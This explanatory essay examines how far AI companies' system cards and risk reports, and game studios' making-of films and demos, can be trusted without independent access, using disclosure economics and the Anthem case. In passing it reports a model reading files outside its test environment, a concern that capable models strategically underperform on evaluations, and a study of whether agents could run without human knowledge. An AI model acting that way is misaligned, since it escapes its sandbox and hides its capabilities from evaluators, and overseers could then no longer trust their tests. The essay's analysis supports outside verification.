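# How far can a developer's own account of its development process be trusted without independent access?

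## What does a developer disclose, and what would count as checking it?

A making-of film about a video game and a system card for an AI model are both made by the party that gains most if the audience believes them. The studio wants to sell the game. The AI company, whose system card describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards, wants customers and governments to accept that the model is fit for release. These motives don't make either account untrue, but in both cases the people who did the work also described it and chose what to include.

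Outsiders sometimes investigate a company themselves. Reporters interview staff, courts order companies to hand over documents, regulators inspect, and independent testers run the product. Comparing their findings with the company's published account is the obvious way to judge how far to trust such accounts. But companies publish very different kinds of statements, and some outsiders get much more access than others.

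### Claims about the product and claims about the process

A disclosure is anything a developer publishes about its product or how it made the product, such as a studio's list of the fixes in a game's latest update or the price list for an AI model. A curated account is a disclosure whose content the developer, or someone it pays, selected and edited. One example is a making-of film that a studio commissioned. Another is *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the web page on which Anthropic, the American AI company, launched that model. The page includes the story of a tester who moved 680,000 lines of code to a new system in under a day, and Anthropic chose both the tester and the story. A studio could also disclose without curating, by opening its entire bug database to the public.

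A product claim is a statement about what the finished product does, which an outsider with the product can test. "The game runs at sixty frames per second on this console" is a product claim. So is Anthropic's statement that Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than its predecessor, Opus 5. A customer can put the same jobs through both models and compare the bills. (Anthropic limits the figure to "typical workloads", so a customer with unusual work might get a different number without having caught anyone in an error.)

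A process claim is a statement about what happened during development that no one can confirm from the finished product alone. A game studio makes one when it announces that nobody had to work weekends to finish a game. Anthropic makes one in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two forms of a single model. The company says its test results come from the final snapshots, meaning the last saved copies from training, unless it specifies otherwise.

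The difference matters because more testing of a product cannot verify a claim about how it was made. A buyer can play a game to find out whether it runs, but not whether the studio's staff worked long hours or whether a producer ignored a programmer's warning about a fault. Testing an AI model reveals just as little about how it was developed, and some of the statements that bear most on safety are about development. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the company's internal measures do not show AI doubling the pace of its development work in a sustained way. Talking to Opus 5.5 could not settle whether that is true, so checking it would require the company's records of its own progress.

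Process claims can be checked, but only with evidence beyond the developer's own account, such as records or testimony from staff and other participants. For example, Anthropic says on its launch page that outside evaluators tested Opus 5.5 before release, and one of them, the nonprofit METR, has published its own summary of the work, which gives readers a second account of the testing.

Many statements involve both the product and the process behind it. Anyone with the model and the questions can check a benchmark score by rerunning the benchmark, a standard test that developers use to compare models. But a high score means much less if the developer trained the model on those same questions, and whether it did so is a matter of process. Some product claims are also hard to check because they describe a version the developer didn't release. In the biology exercises for Mythos 5.1, participants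 generally used an earlier "helpful-only" copy, which lacked the safeguards against harmful requests. An outsider with either of the two released forms cannot test a claim about what that copy can do.

### System cards, safety frameworks and risk reports

Three kinds of document carry most of what AI companies disclose about safety.

A system card is the document an AI company publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic publishes one with each release, and the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long.

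A safety framework is an AI company's standing policy on which dangers it tests for and how it will respond to the results. Examples include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

In a risk report, an AI company assesses the danger its models pose, given the safeguards in place, and explains its reasoning. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers all of the company's models as of July 15 that year, whereas a system card covers a single release.

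Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risk is spread across all three documents. The framework sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons of these types. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, the company says it is hard to be fully confident whether the model passes that threshold, and that it applies the matching protections anyway. It concludes that the remaining risk of catastrophe is low but not negligible, but refers readers to the risk report for the full argument.

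Samadi (2026) observes in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* that companies have not settled on a meaning for "system card". Google DeepMind often publishes similar material as a "model card", a term that researchers proposed in 2019 for a short document on a trained model's intended use and performance. It is therefore safer to compare these documents by their contents than by their titles.

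All three are curated accounts, even when they include unflattering facts. Anthropic reports in the Mythos 5.1 card that an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. But Anthropic itself decided how to describe the incident and rated its severity as low.

### Four ways an account can mislead

The simplest way a developer's account can fail is by including a false statement, which need not be a lie. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally said that the company trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. Anthropic acknowledged in a correction dated November 24, 2025 that it had trained on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets. It added that the reported scores came from a semi-private set on which it did not train, so the mistake may not have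 made the model look any better. But the card still misdescribed the development process, and people using Opus 4.5 could not have been expected to spot the error.

Omissions are harder to deal with because they leave the reader with nothing to test. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Some omissions have good reasons. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. But a reader cannot tell whether a company withheld information for reasons like these or to avoid embarrassment.

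A developer's examples can also all be true but unrepresentative. The tester with the 680,000 lines of code may well have finished in a day, but a reader who wants to know how Opus 5.5 generally handles such jobs needs to know how many other testers tried one and how they did. A studio that films its team during one good week creates the same problem. Developers sometimes warn readers about this. As Samadi notes, OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 card that the examples in it were selective.

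Finally, a statement can be true when the developer publishes it but soon go out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9, 2026, originally described the first version of the safeguards around the development of advanced language models. Two days later, Anthropic rewrote the description to cover a newer safeguard, which makes the system fall back to an Opus model when it triggers, so copies saved before then are out of date. Safety frameworks also change, though more slowly. Anthropic dates version 3.2 of its policy to April 29, 2026, ten weeks before version 3.4 took effect, so a statement about what the policy requires means little without a date.

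A reader who checks an account sentence by sentence may catch false statements and, by checking the dates, outdated ones. The reader will miss omissions and slanted selections, because catching them requires the material that the developer left out.

### A ladder of access

Verification is a check of a claim by someone other than its author, using evidence the author did not select. Access to that evidence is the main difference between verifying a claim and reading it carefully. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification from evaluation, by which they mean measuring or analysing what a system or an organisation is like. Measuring how well a model finds software flaws is evaluation, while confirming that the company ran the tests it reported is verification.

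Verifying a claim about process usually requires independent access, meaning the ability to see people, records or systems without the developer deciding what the outsider reports. Six degrees of access form a rough ladder, and the developer generally has less control over the result at each step up. Outsiders on higher steps do not necessarily see more; a guest with a company laptop, for example, may well see more than a judge.

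People who have only public documents have the least access. They can compare a system card with the framework behind it, look for contradictions, and track changes between versions, but they cannot establish that anything happened the way the developer described it.

Next, outsiders who can use the product can test claims about it, but not claims about how it was developed. With AI, the product may also be a poor guide to what the company has built. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer might run certain dangerous systems only internally, or give selected customers versions with fewer guardrails. They also expect more capable models to be more likely to underperform strategically, in which case test results would understate what the models can do.

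The third rung is granted access, where the developer allows the access and approves the result. The tests of Opus 5.5 worked roughly like this. METR (2026) had ten business days with the model and drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final wording. Anthropic had more control over a review of its August risk report, which it could redact or veto entirely. For that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. They state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Access on these terms can reveal facts that the public could not have found. But it is not independent access, even if no reviewer yields to the company, because readers see only the reviews that the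 company did not veto.

On the fourth rung, the developer grants access and gives up the right to approve the resulting report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all did so for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of whether AI agents inside those companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company shared its most capable internal models and non-public information, and none had the right to approve the industry-wide report. Each could still redact non-public information about itself, or withdraw silently before approving the release of any such information. METR also acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

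Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it began giving a METR team access close to that of its own employees. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. The company can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

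Even without a veto, a developer can keep much of the evidence hidden. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk and to disclose that the redactions mattered. Readers therefore learned what METR concluded and roughly how much they were missing, but could not retrace the reasoning.

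A more basic objection to granted access of any kind is that the developer could withdraw it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that Anthropic could revoke at will whatever authority METR has over it. Gyges wrote this a month before the October terms came out, but giving up a veto over publication does not obviously answer the objection, because a company that cannot stop one report may still be able to end the access needed for the next.

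Confidential sources, the fifth rung, do not need the company's permission to talk. An employee who speaks privately to a reporter can describe the overtime, the argument before release or the warning that a manager dismissed, which a curated account is most likely to leave out. But the source now chooses what to disclose. Sources may have a grievance or know only their own part of the project, and readers who don't know their names cannot judge whether either is true. A reporter can partly make up for this by finding several people who were present or by obtaining the documents.

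Compelled access, which a court, a regulator or a law forces on the developer, ranks highest. It can produce internal messages and sworn testimony that the company would not have volunteered, with penalties for withholding or lying. What it covers depends on the legal question. A lawsuit over unpaid overtime, for example, gives nobody a reason to ask how a team tested its product. Compelled access also tends to come late, often after the harm. The company's own staff or lawyers usually search the files, and they cannot hand over a record that nobody kept. Courts can also seal what the parties exchange, so a judge may know whether the published account was accurate while the public does not.

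## When does a developer have reason to tell the truth unasked?

Courts and regulators examine very few of the statements companies publish, so readers usually have to rely on the developer's own reasons for being honest. Economists have studied those reasons since the early 1980s, mostly in dealings between sellers and buyers. Their best-known result is that, under certain conditions, a seller will reveal everything it knows, including bad news, even if no law requires it.

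### Why a seller might volunteer bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the argument with boxes of apples. A box can hold from 0 to 100 apples. Buyers can't look inside before they pay, but they know the seller has counted. The seller may print the exact number on the box, print something vague like "at least three apples", or print nothing, but may not lie.

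Suppose buyers start by assuming that a blank box holds an average number of apples, about 50. Any seller with more than 50 then loses money by leaving the box blank, so they all print labels. Buyers realize that the remaining blank boxes hold 50 apples or fewer and lower their guess to about 25, so sellers with 26 to 50 apples want labels too. The guess keeps falling until buyers assume that a blank box is empty. Economists call this unravelling. The same reasoning applies to vague labels. Grossman argues that "at least six apples" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven.

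*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can always reveal everything, so he will give a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product as the full truth would. But a rational buyer's opinion is correct on average across all the products given the same report. If a vague report makes some products look better than they are, it must make others look worse, and the salesmen with those products would do better to reveal everything.

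Neither argument relies on competition or repeat customers. Grossman deliberately chose a monopolist who will never see the buyer again, because that seller has the most to gain from misleading people. But the arguments do need some other assumptions:

- Disclosure costs the seller nothing.
- Buyers can check any statement after the sale, also at no cost, so the seller does not lie.
- Buyers know that the seller has the information.
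- Buyers understand the seller's motives and assume the worst about whatever the seller leaves out.
- Everyone agrees on which news is good.

Even a small disclosure cost stops the unravelling early. Smith's Stanford teaching slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, work through a standard model in which disclosure has a fixed cost, c. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a seller with quality T is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Disclosing leaves that seller with T − c. Every seller below T stays silent, so buyers value a silent seller at the group's average quality, T/2. Setting T − c = T/2 gives T = 2c. If the cost is 0.1, every seller with quality below 0.2 stays silent.

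Disclosure costs need not be financial. Anthropic says it withholds some safety information because the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and both count as costs of disclosure. These reasons may be sincere, but they also mean that readers can't assume a gap in the company's account hides bad news. Grossman used his result to argue against laws that force sellers to disclose, but he told readers to view that conclusion with "extreme caution" where disclosure is costly.

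Buyers also have limited time. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only k pieces of data out of a larger number, and found an equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing only its own behaviour) where the salesman reports the k most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported. Someone reading a handful of testers' stories on a launch page should make the same assumption about the stories left out, but usually doesn't know how many testers there were, whereas Milgrom's buyer knows how many pieces of data exist.

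### Tests that nobody knows about

Milgrom acknowledged that he had given his buyer the extreme power to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about information that would cost their firms nothing to reveal. In the version of his answer economists now teach, investors don't know whether the manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

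Suppose a model's true score on a safety test is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With probability p, the developer has run the test and knows the score; otherwise it has no result. The developer wants the public to think as highly of the model as possible, so it will publish scores above some threshold t and hide the others. The value of t depends on what the public infers when the developer publishes nothing.

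A developer with no result is silent with probability 1 − p, and its model's quality averages 1/2. A developer hiding a score below t is silent with probability pt, and its model's quality averages t/2. So the average quality behind a silence is

((1 − p)/2 + pt²/2) / ((1 − p) + pt)

A developer whose score is exactly t gains nothing by publishing and nothing by hiding, so this average must equal t. Multiplying out gives

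pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

The threshold t is about 0.41 when p is 0.5 and about 0.24 when p is 0.9. As p approaches 1, t falls to zero and disclosure becomes full, as it was for the apple seller.

If the public thinks there is an even chance that a developer ran a particular safety test, the developer does best to withhold any score below 0.41. When no score is reported, the public assumes 0.41, although the withheld scores average only about 0.21. Nobody has lied, and the public has reasoned correctly, but it overrates developers that withheld a score and underrates those that never ran the test because it can't tell them apart.

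When the probability p that a developer holds a result rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a developer that holds one hides it less often (24% of the time, down from 41%), but a much larger share of silences conceal a bad score (about 68%, up from 29%). *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) makes the general point that, for any fixed threshold, the more likely a sender is to hold evidence, the more likely its silence is to be concealment.

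A developer therefore takes the least risk when it keeps quiet about a test that nobody knows it ran. Outsiders can make silence riskier just by learning that the test took place, even if they never see the results. A safety framework that names the tests in advance helps, because readers then know which results a system card should contain. Medicine has public registers of clinical trials for much the same reason. A veto over an outside review also matters more when the review is secret, because nobody will notice that the report is missing.

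The example treats p as fixed, but real developers choose which tests to run. A developer that expects to have to publish every result may prefer not to learn what a test would show, so a rule that penalizes silence could lead to less testing instead of more disclosure.

The timing of a disclosure can sometimes reveal that a developer had been withholding information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, considered what happens when investors learn bad news from another source. Managers may then release what they know to show that things are less bad than investors fear, which also reveals that they had been withholding it. An AI company would likewise reveal that it had held back a mildly disappointing test result if it released the result months later in response to a damaging leak.

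### When a warning is also an advertisement

The assumption that everyone agrees on which news is good holds less well for AI safety than for simple products such as apples. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The disclosure was alarming, but it also publicized how capable Anthropic's model was. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

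Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that holds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If the laboratory issues a warning, defenders can patch their systems, but a rival may infer that the laboratory has made a technical advance and speed up its own research. Laboratories with a valuable lead lose the most from this, so they keep quiet more often than laboratories that are further behind, even when both have the same evidence. In one numerical illustration, about 18% of the advanced laboratories with evidence of a hazard report it, compared with 28% of the others. Ding chose the inputs, so the direction of the gap is more informative than its size. The direction also depends on the rival still being able to close the lead.

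This means that while a missing label on a box of apples points to the worst product, a missing warning from an AI company might point to the most advanced company, whose dangerous results the public would most like to hear about. Ding suggests comparing the warnings that laboratories choose to publish with confidential logs of all their evaluations, which they would have to file with an oversight body or an outside evaluator. In the model, giving laboratories a confidential way to warn defenders also helps, cutting the chance that a public warning sets off a race from about 61% to 8% in the same illustration.

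### Are people suspicious enough?

Unravelling also requires an audience that assumes the worst when information is withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. The sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the receiver or leave the message blank, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more if the guess was high.

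In theory, a sender with a 2 or more should always show it, and a receiver who gets a blank message should guess 1. In practice, senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much the senders withheld. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about blank messages unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

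Experience probably makes regulators and journalists who read safety documents for a living better judges than students guessing numbers for small sums. But their task is also much harder than the game was. Every receiver knew that the sender had a number and knew the full range it came from. People who read system cards don't know whether the developer has an undisclosed result or what range it could fall in. They also seldom get the feedback that the receivers needed, because results that a company withholds tend to stay hidden.

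### Claims that nobody can check

All of these senders could prove what they said. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are free to send and that the audience cannot verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such messages can still carry some information if the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing. In effect, the speaker reports which of several ranges a value falls in, rather than the exact value.

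Suppose again that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The public wants to believe the truth, and the developer wants it to believe a figure 0.1 too high. If the developer announces an exact number, the public will suspect that it has added a bit. But the developer can credibly say "low" or "high" if the two words divide the scale at 0.3. The public then guesses the middle of the range it hears, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A developer whose quality is exactly 0.3 wants the public to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Developers below 0.3 prefer to say "low" and those above it prefer to say "high", so both have reason to tell the truth.

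If the developer's bias is only 0.01, its claims can divide the scale into as many as seven ranges, and the public learns a good deal. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the dividing point falls to zero and the public learns nothing from what the developer says. In the example, "high" covers 70% of the scale, which makes it the vaguer of the two claims, so even honest praise of one's own product conveys less than an honest admission.

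Many companies that announce a product want the public to think as highly of it as possible, however good it is. The public then learns nothing from the announcement, because every developer will use whichever words impress people most. Lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare make a similar point about pure conflict, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Both sides then do exactly as well as they would if the speaker's words were meaningless.

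How much weight an unprovable statement deserves therefore depends on what it is about. An AI company and its customers both want to avoid a disaster, so the company's warning to stop using a version at once deserves attention even without evidence. Its claim that it tested the version thoroughly deserves less weight, because the claim would help the company whether or not it was true.

Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most earlier theory into two groups: models where speakers can withhold information but not lie, and models of cheap talk, where they can lie without penalty. In Kartik's own model, which falls between the two, speakers can lie but face a penalty for it. Most product claims are close to the first group because buyers can check them. A studio that promises sixty frames per second knows that buyers will find out within an hour whether the promise is true.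 For the general public, claims about the development process start out close to cheap talk.

Records can make a developer's claims about its process verifiable. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye (1986) assumes that managers can prove what they know, and defends the assumption by pointing out that they learn about their firms from reading and drafting budgets. Developers have training logs, test results, timesheets and emails. If nobody outside will ever see the logs, a developer risks little by falsely claiming that "these scores come from the final version of the model", but it risks more if an auditor might check. So independent access can make a developer more honest before anyone uses it, as long as the developer expects that someone will.

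Claims that something did not happen are harder to verify. One timesheet can refute "nobody worked weekends", but confirming it takes all of them, plus some assurance that staff recorded their hours honestly. "We ran no other tests" has the same problem, and Milgrom had to assume that his buyer could verify a similar statement.

### What can stand in for checking?

A developer that expects to be in business for a long time may tell the truth to protect future sales. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) gives the classic account of this incentive for product quality. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises the mechanism, in which customers pay more than the product costs to make and sellers keep quality high to avoid losing that profit on future sales.

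If a lie earns a company G and getting caught would lose it V in future profits, honesty is more profitable when V times the chance of getting caught is greater than G. Buyers will almost certainly catch a false claim about frame rate, so even a modest reputation is enough to deter one. If the chance of getting caught is 1%, as it might be for a false claim about who objected to a release, V has to be more than a hundred times G. Reputation deters lying least when a company badly needs its next launch to succeed, because telling the truth may leave it with no future profits to protect.

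There is some evidence that such motives matter. Smith cites a study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that found standard disclosure models cannot explain how often managers volunteer bad forecasts, and suggests that the managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming or may fear lawsuits. Anthropic's correction about the training data for Opus 4.5 would fit this pattern, since customers were unlikely to find the error. But a good reputation also makes concealment easier. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) models managers who hide bad news only some of the time. The more candid investors think a manager is, the more likely they are to read silence as innocent, so the manager gains more by occasionally hiding bad news.

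Liability works best on specific statements. If a company gives the wrong date for a safety test, a court can compare it with the records, but there is almost nothing to disprove if the company calls its testing "rigorous". Grossman gives the similar example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. The threat of penalties, whether under general fraud law or rules written for AI companies, may therefore make disclosures vaguer as well as more accurate. A law against lying also does nothing about omissions, since a seller who says nothing counts as truthful in Grossman's model.

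A law can also require disclosure. Grossman thought such laws seem most useful when buyers don't know what to ask, which fairly describes most people's position towards an AI company. But he worried that sellers afraid of being sued would publish so much material, much of it irrelevant, that buyers could no longer find the important parts. A 200-page system card can create the same difficulty, whatever the reason for its length.

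A developer can also make a promise that would be expensive to keep if its claims were false. Grossman's example is a warranty. If a manufacturer promises $1,000 to any buyer whose machine breaks down, the promise costs it about $20 per machine when 2% fail and $200 when 20% do. Buyers can therefore learn something about the machine's reliability from the offer without understanding engineering. Grossman was surprised that sellers don't make such promises more often, and remarked that he could not buy theft insurance from the seller of a burglar alarm.

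A warranty works only if both sides can observe the event that triggers it and the seller can pay when it happens. Warranties are therefore a poor guarantee against a catastrophe, which might bankrupt the company or occur long after the sale. But they can support some claims about process. A studio that promises triple pay for weekend work gives its staff a reason to record every weekend they work. An AI company can similarly give up its veto before an outside evaluator starts work, as Anthropic did for METR in October 2026. The company doesn't yet know what the evaluator will find, so the promise is riskier for a company with something to hide.

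Finally, a developer has reason to disclose a problem if employees may reveal it anyway. If fifty people know about an ignored warning and each independently has a 2% chance of telling someone outside, the chance that at least one of them does is about 64%. Real employees don't decide independently, since they may share a loyalty to the project, own stock in the company, or fear the same boss. The threat of a leak is most credible when many people know the facts, when the company can't punish them for speaking, and when they can point to records. A secret known only to three executives is unlikely to come out unless a court forces disclosure.

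## What do making-of films and demos leave out?

Film and game studios have published accounts of their own work for much longer than AI companies have. In 1936, 20th Century-Fox made a filmed tour of its departments, and in the early 1990s game publishers began selling special editions with behind-the-scenes material. Scholars have had time to work out what such accounts tend to leave out. For a few games, reporters have also interviewed the people who did the work, so readers can compare the promotional account with a second one.

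### Hardship without conflict

In 2005, the media scholar Craig Hight found that the extras on film DVDs contained no doubts about whether the film would succeed, no sign of tension in its production, and little about money or politics. Glas (2016) quotes this description at the start of *Paratextual Play*, a study of making-of material for games. Glas grants that such material lets developers explain how and why they made certain decisions, but warns that the creative process it presents may not resemble the real one.

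Much of this is due to how Hollywood commissioned these films. *The Making of Hollywood Production* (Steinhart, 2018) uses archives and interviews to reconstruct how studios made "promotional featurettes" in the 1960s. These usually lasted five to ten minutes and ran mostly on television. A studio hired an outside agency, which normally submitted a script for approval before filming. A small crew then visited the set for three to five days, and an editor combined the footage with scenes from the film and added a narrator. A crew with so little time would be unlikely to film a serious argument, even if it wanted to.

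Television networks also influenced the format, because they would show a featurette free of charge only if it didn't look like an advertisement. The agencies needed another subject, and the making of the film was an obvious one. Behind-the-scenes films therefore arose partly because they helped studios get around a rule against advertising.

These featurettes show plenty of hardship. In one for *Lawrence of Arabia*, the crew endures sandstorms and scorching heat, and in another, cameramen set up on the edge of sea cliffs for *The Guns of Navarone*. But the difficulties come from deserts, cliffs and oceans, and a resourceful crew overcomes them under a determined director. (The script for a *Lost Command* featurette compared the director to a military chief of staff.) Hight's point about missing tension therefore applies to difficulties that a studio causes for itself, such as a bad schedule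 or an indecisive producer, which would spoil the story.

Steinhart also found that the focus on directors and stars pushed ordinary workers and the economics of production into the background, though they were sometimes still visible in the footage. In the featurette for *The Night of the Iguana*, the actor Deborah Kerr explains that climbing a hill to the set every day turned her legs to "jelly", and the footage shows Mexican labourers struggling up with building materials. Nobody chose those shots to make a point about labour, but a careful viewer can see the cheap labour that Steinhart thinks was an important reason for filming abroad. Raw footage is harder to control than a script, and a written account contains nothing similar that might reveal what its writer left out.

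Making-ofs for wildlife films are supposed to show how the crew got the pictures. Louson (2021), in *Performing authenticity*, argues that recent ones put on a performance of honest filmmaking that doesn't interfere with nature. They emphasize remote locations, harsh conditions and the crew's expertise. They give viewers more access to the filming than before, but they have not disclosed some kinds of staging, including composite characters, in which several animals are presented as one.

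One of Louson's examples is the making-of for *Chimpanzee* (2012), a Disney film about an orphaned chimp called Oscar, whose group fights off a rival gang led by Scar. Tobias Deschner, a primatologist who worked with the film crew, said in the Max Planck Society's *The silver screen comes to the jungle* that the fight never happened in that form. Oscar's group lives in Côte d'Ivoire and Scar's in Uganda. The director, Alastair Fothergill, told the journalist Ulrike von Leszczynski that he had set out to make a feature film with a true background, not a television documentary, and that he thought people understood this. Viewers may have understood this, but they could not have worked out from the film where the two groups lived. They needed someone who had been there to tell them, and Deschner did so even though he liked the film and hoped it would help protect the species.

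Glas owns a numbered copy of the "Director's Cut" of *Rise of the Robots*, a much-hyped fighting game that critics panned in 1994. This edition's extra disc has a making-of story by a game journalist, short videos of unfinished work and hundreds of stills, some of them showing experiments that never reached the game. Glas finds the material surprisingly unfiltered by today's standards, but still thinks it was meant to make the game look like more than it was.

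### Two demos and what lay behind them

Two of the best-known cases, the games *Anthem* and *Cyberpunk 2077*, suggest that a demo is only somewhat harder to fake than a making-of film, even though the audience sees the product itself. Jason Schreier investigated both, in *How BioWare's Anthem Went Wrong* (2019) for Kotaku, a games news site, and in a January 2021 report on *Cyberpunk 2077* for Bloomberg. Most of his sources were anonymous.

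| | *Anthem* | *Cyberpunk 2077* |
|---|---|---|
| Studio | BioWare (Canada and US), owned by Electronic Arts | CD Projekt Red (Poland) |
| Demo | 7 minutes, June 2017 | 48 minutes, shown to the press in June 2018 and the public that August |
| Start of full production, according to staff | About 18 months before release | Late 2016 |
| Release | February 2019 | December 2020 |
| People interviewed | 19 | About 20 |

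BioWare showed its online shooter *Anthem* at the games trade show E3. Screen Rant (2017) reported that the footage was captured in the game, in real time, on an Xbox One X. International Business Times reported that when fans wondered whether anything could look that good, one of the game's designers replied on Twitter that the demo was "real, in-engine and playable".

A developer who spoke to Schreier two years later said much of the demo was fake, "like most E3 demos". According to the team, *Anthem* was still in pre-production at the time of the demo, the stage when a studio works out what it is making. BioWare had barely built one mission. Staff didn't know how large the world would be, how far players could fly, or whether they had the technology for what they had just shown.

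The designer's statement and the developer's can both be true, because software built only for seven minutes of filming can still run in real time on a real console. The designer was answering fans' question about graphics. It would have been more useful to know whether the features on screen existed outside the demo, and several turned out not to. In the demo, a player walks out of the base straight into the wilderness, but in the finished game the player first goes through a mission menu and a loading screen. Players in the demo see new equipment as they pick it up, whereas buyers had to wait until the end of the mission. Kotaku also compared the early footage with the released game and found that the release had a sparser base and a smaller world with fewer spontaneous encounters with wildlife.

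BioWare first made the demo to impress its parent company, Electronic Arts. Early in 2017 Patrick Söderlund, the executive to whom BioWare's leaders reported, played a version of the game and called it unacceptable, according to three people familiar with the events. The team then worked heavy overtime for six weeks to make a new version. The developers had removed flying from the game, but they put it back over a weekend because nothing else made *Anthem* stand out. When one of them asked whether flying was now really in the game, he or she was told, "We'll see." A tester practised the route until the timing was perfect. Söderlund loved the new version, and it became the basis for the public demo.

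So an executive who could cancel the project was also judging it from a performance prepared for him. In an account reported by Kotaku, Mark Darrah, who became *Anthem*'s executive producer in October 2017, recalled that the original team had earlier made a slick film about how BioWare's old way of making games was outdated. He believes the film was meant for executives, and he thought its message was exactly what they wanted to hear. Söderlund had the authority to ask for evidence, but he would have needed to look at the unfinished missions to learn what state the game was in.

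### What BioWare said in reply

BioWare and Electronic Arts declined to comment before publication. BioWare posted a reply, *Anthem Game Development*, on the day Schreier's article came out. Kotaku had sent the company a summary in bullet points, but says BioWare published the post without having had a chance to read the article. In the reply, BioWare objected to an "unfair focus" on individual team members and leaders and said it takes its staff's health very seriously, but it didn't dispute any particular fact.

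The one specific claim about process in BioWare's response is that "crunch", the industry's word for long stretches of overtime, "was not a major topic of feedback in our internal postmortems". Schreier's sources had described late nights, weekends, and colleagues whose doctors had ordered them to take weeks or months off for stress. Only BioWare had the postmortems, so no outsider could check the claim. It could easily be true even if the sources were right, because people who had quit or were on leave may not have taken part, and those who did may have complained more about the indecision that caused the overtime than about the overtime itself. Without knowing who contributed to the postmortems, readers can infer little from them about working conditions.

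BioWare's head, Casey Hudson, conceded more to his own staff than the company had in public. In an internal email that Kotaku (2019) obtained a day and a half later, he told them that "these problems are real" and that solving them was the studio's top priority. He repeated the objection to naming individual developers, which is reasonable whether or not the rest of the article was accurate. He also mentioned changes already planned in response to internal feedback and postmortems.

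Later accounts from named sources have mostly supported Schreier's version. Manveer Heir, a designer who left BioWare in 2017, gave much the same account in PC Gamer of the studio's previous game, *Mass Effect: Andromeda*, though he had not worked on *Anthem*. Darrah's evidence is better because he ran the project. In remarks reported in 2025 in PC Gamer's *Former Anthem lead producer says flying in BioWare's doomed live action shooter*, he said that only one mission existed when he joined, four months after the demo. The team then tore down and rebuilt that mission instead of moving on to others, which hid how little there was for players to do. He also confirmed that BioWare's Texas staff had warned about basic design problems and that the leaders in Canada hadn't really heard them.

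Darrah had six years to read the Kotaku article before giving his account, so his memory isn't fully independent of it. But he didn't use his account to make himself look better. Schreier's sources had praised him as the man who finally made decisions, but Darrah said he had picked up the Canadian office's distrust of the Texas team and made "big missteps" as a result.

### When is a demo just a prototype?

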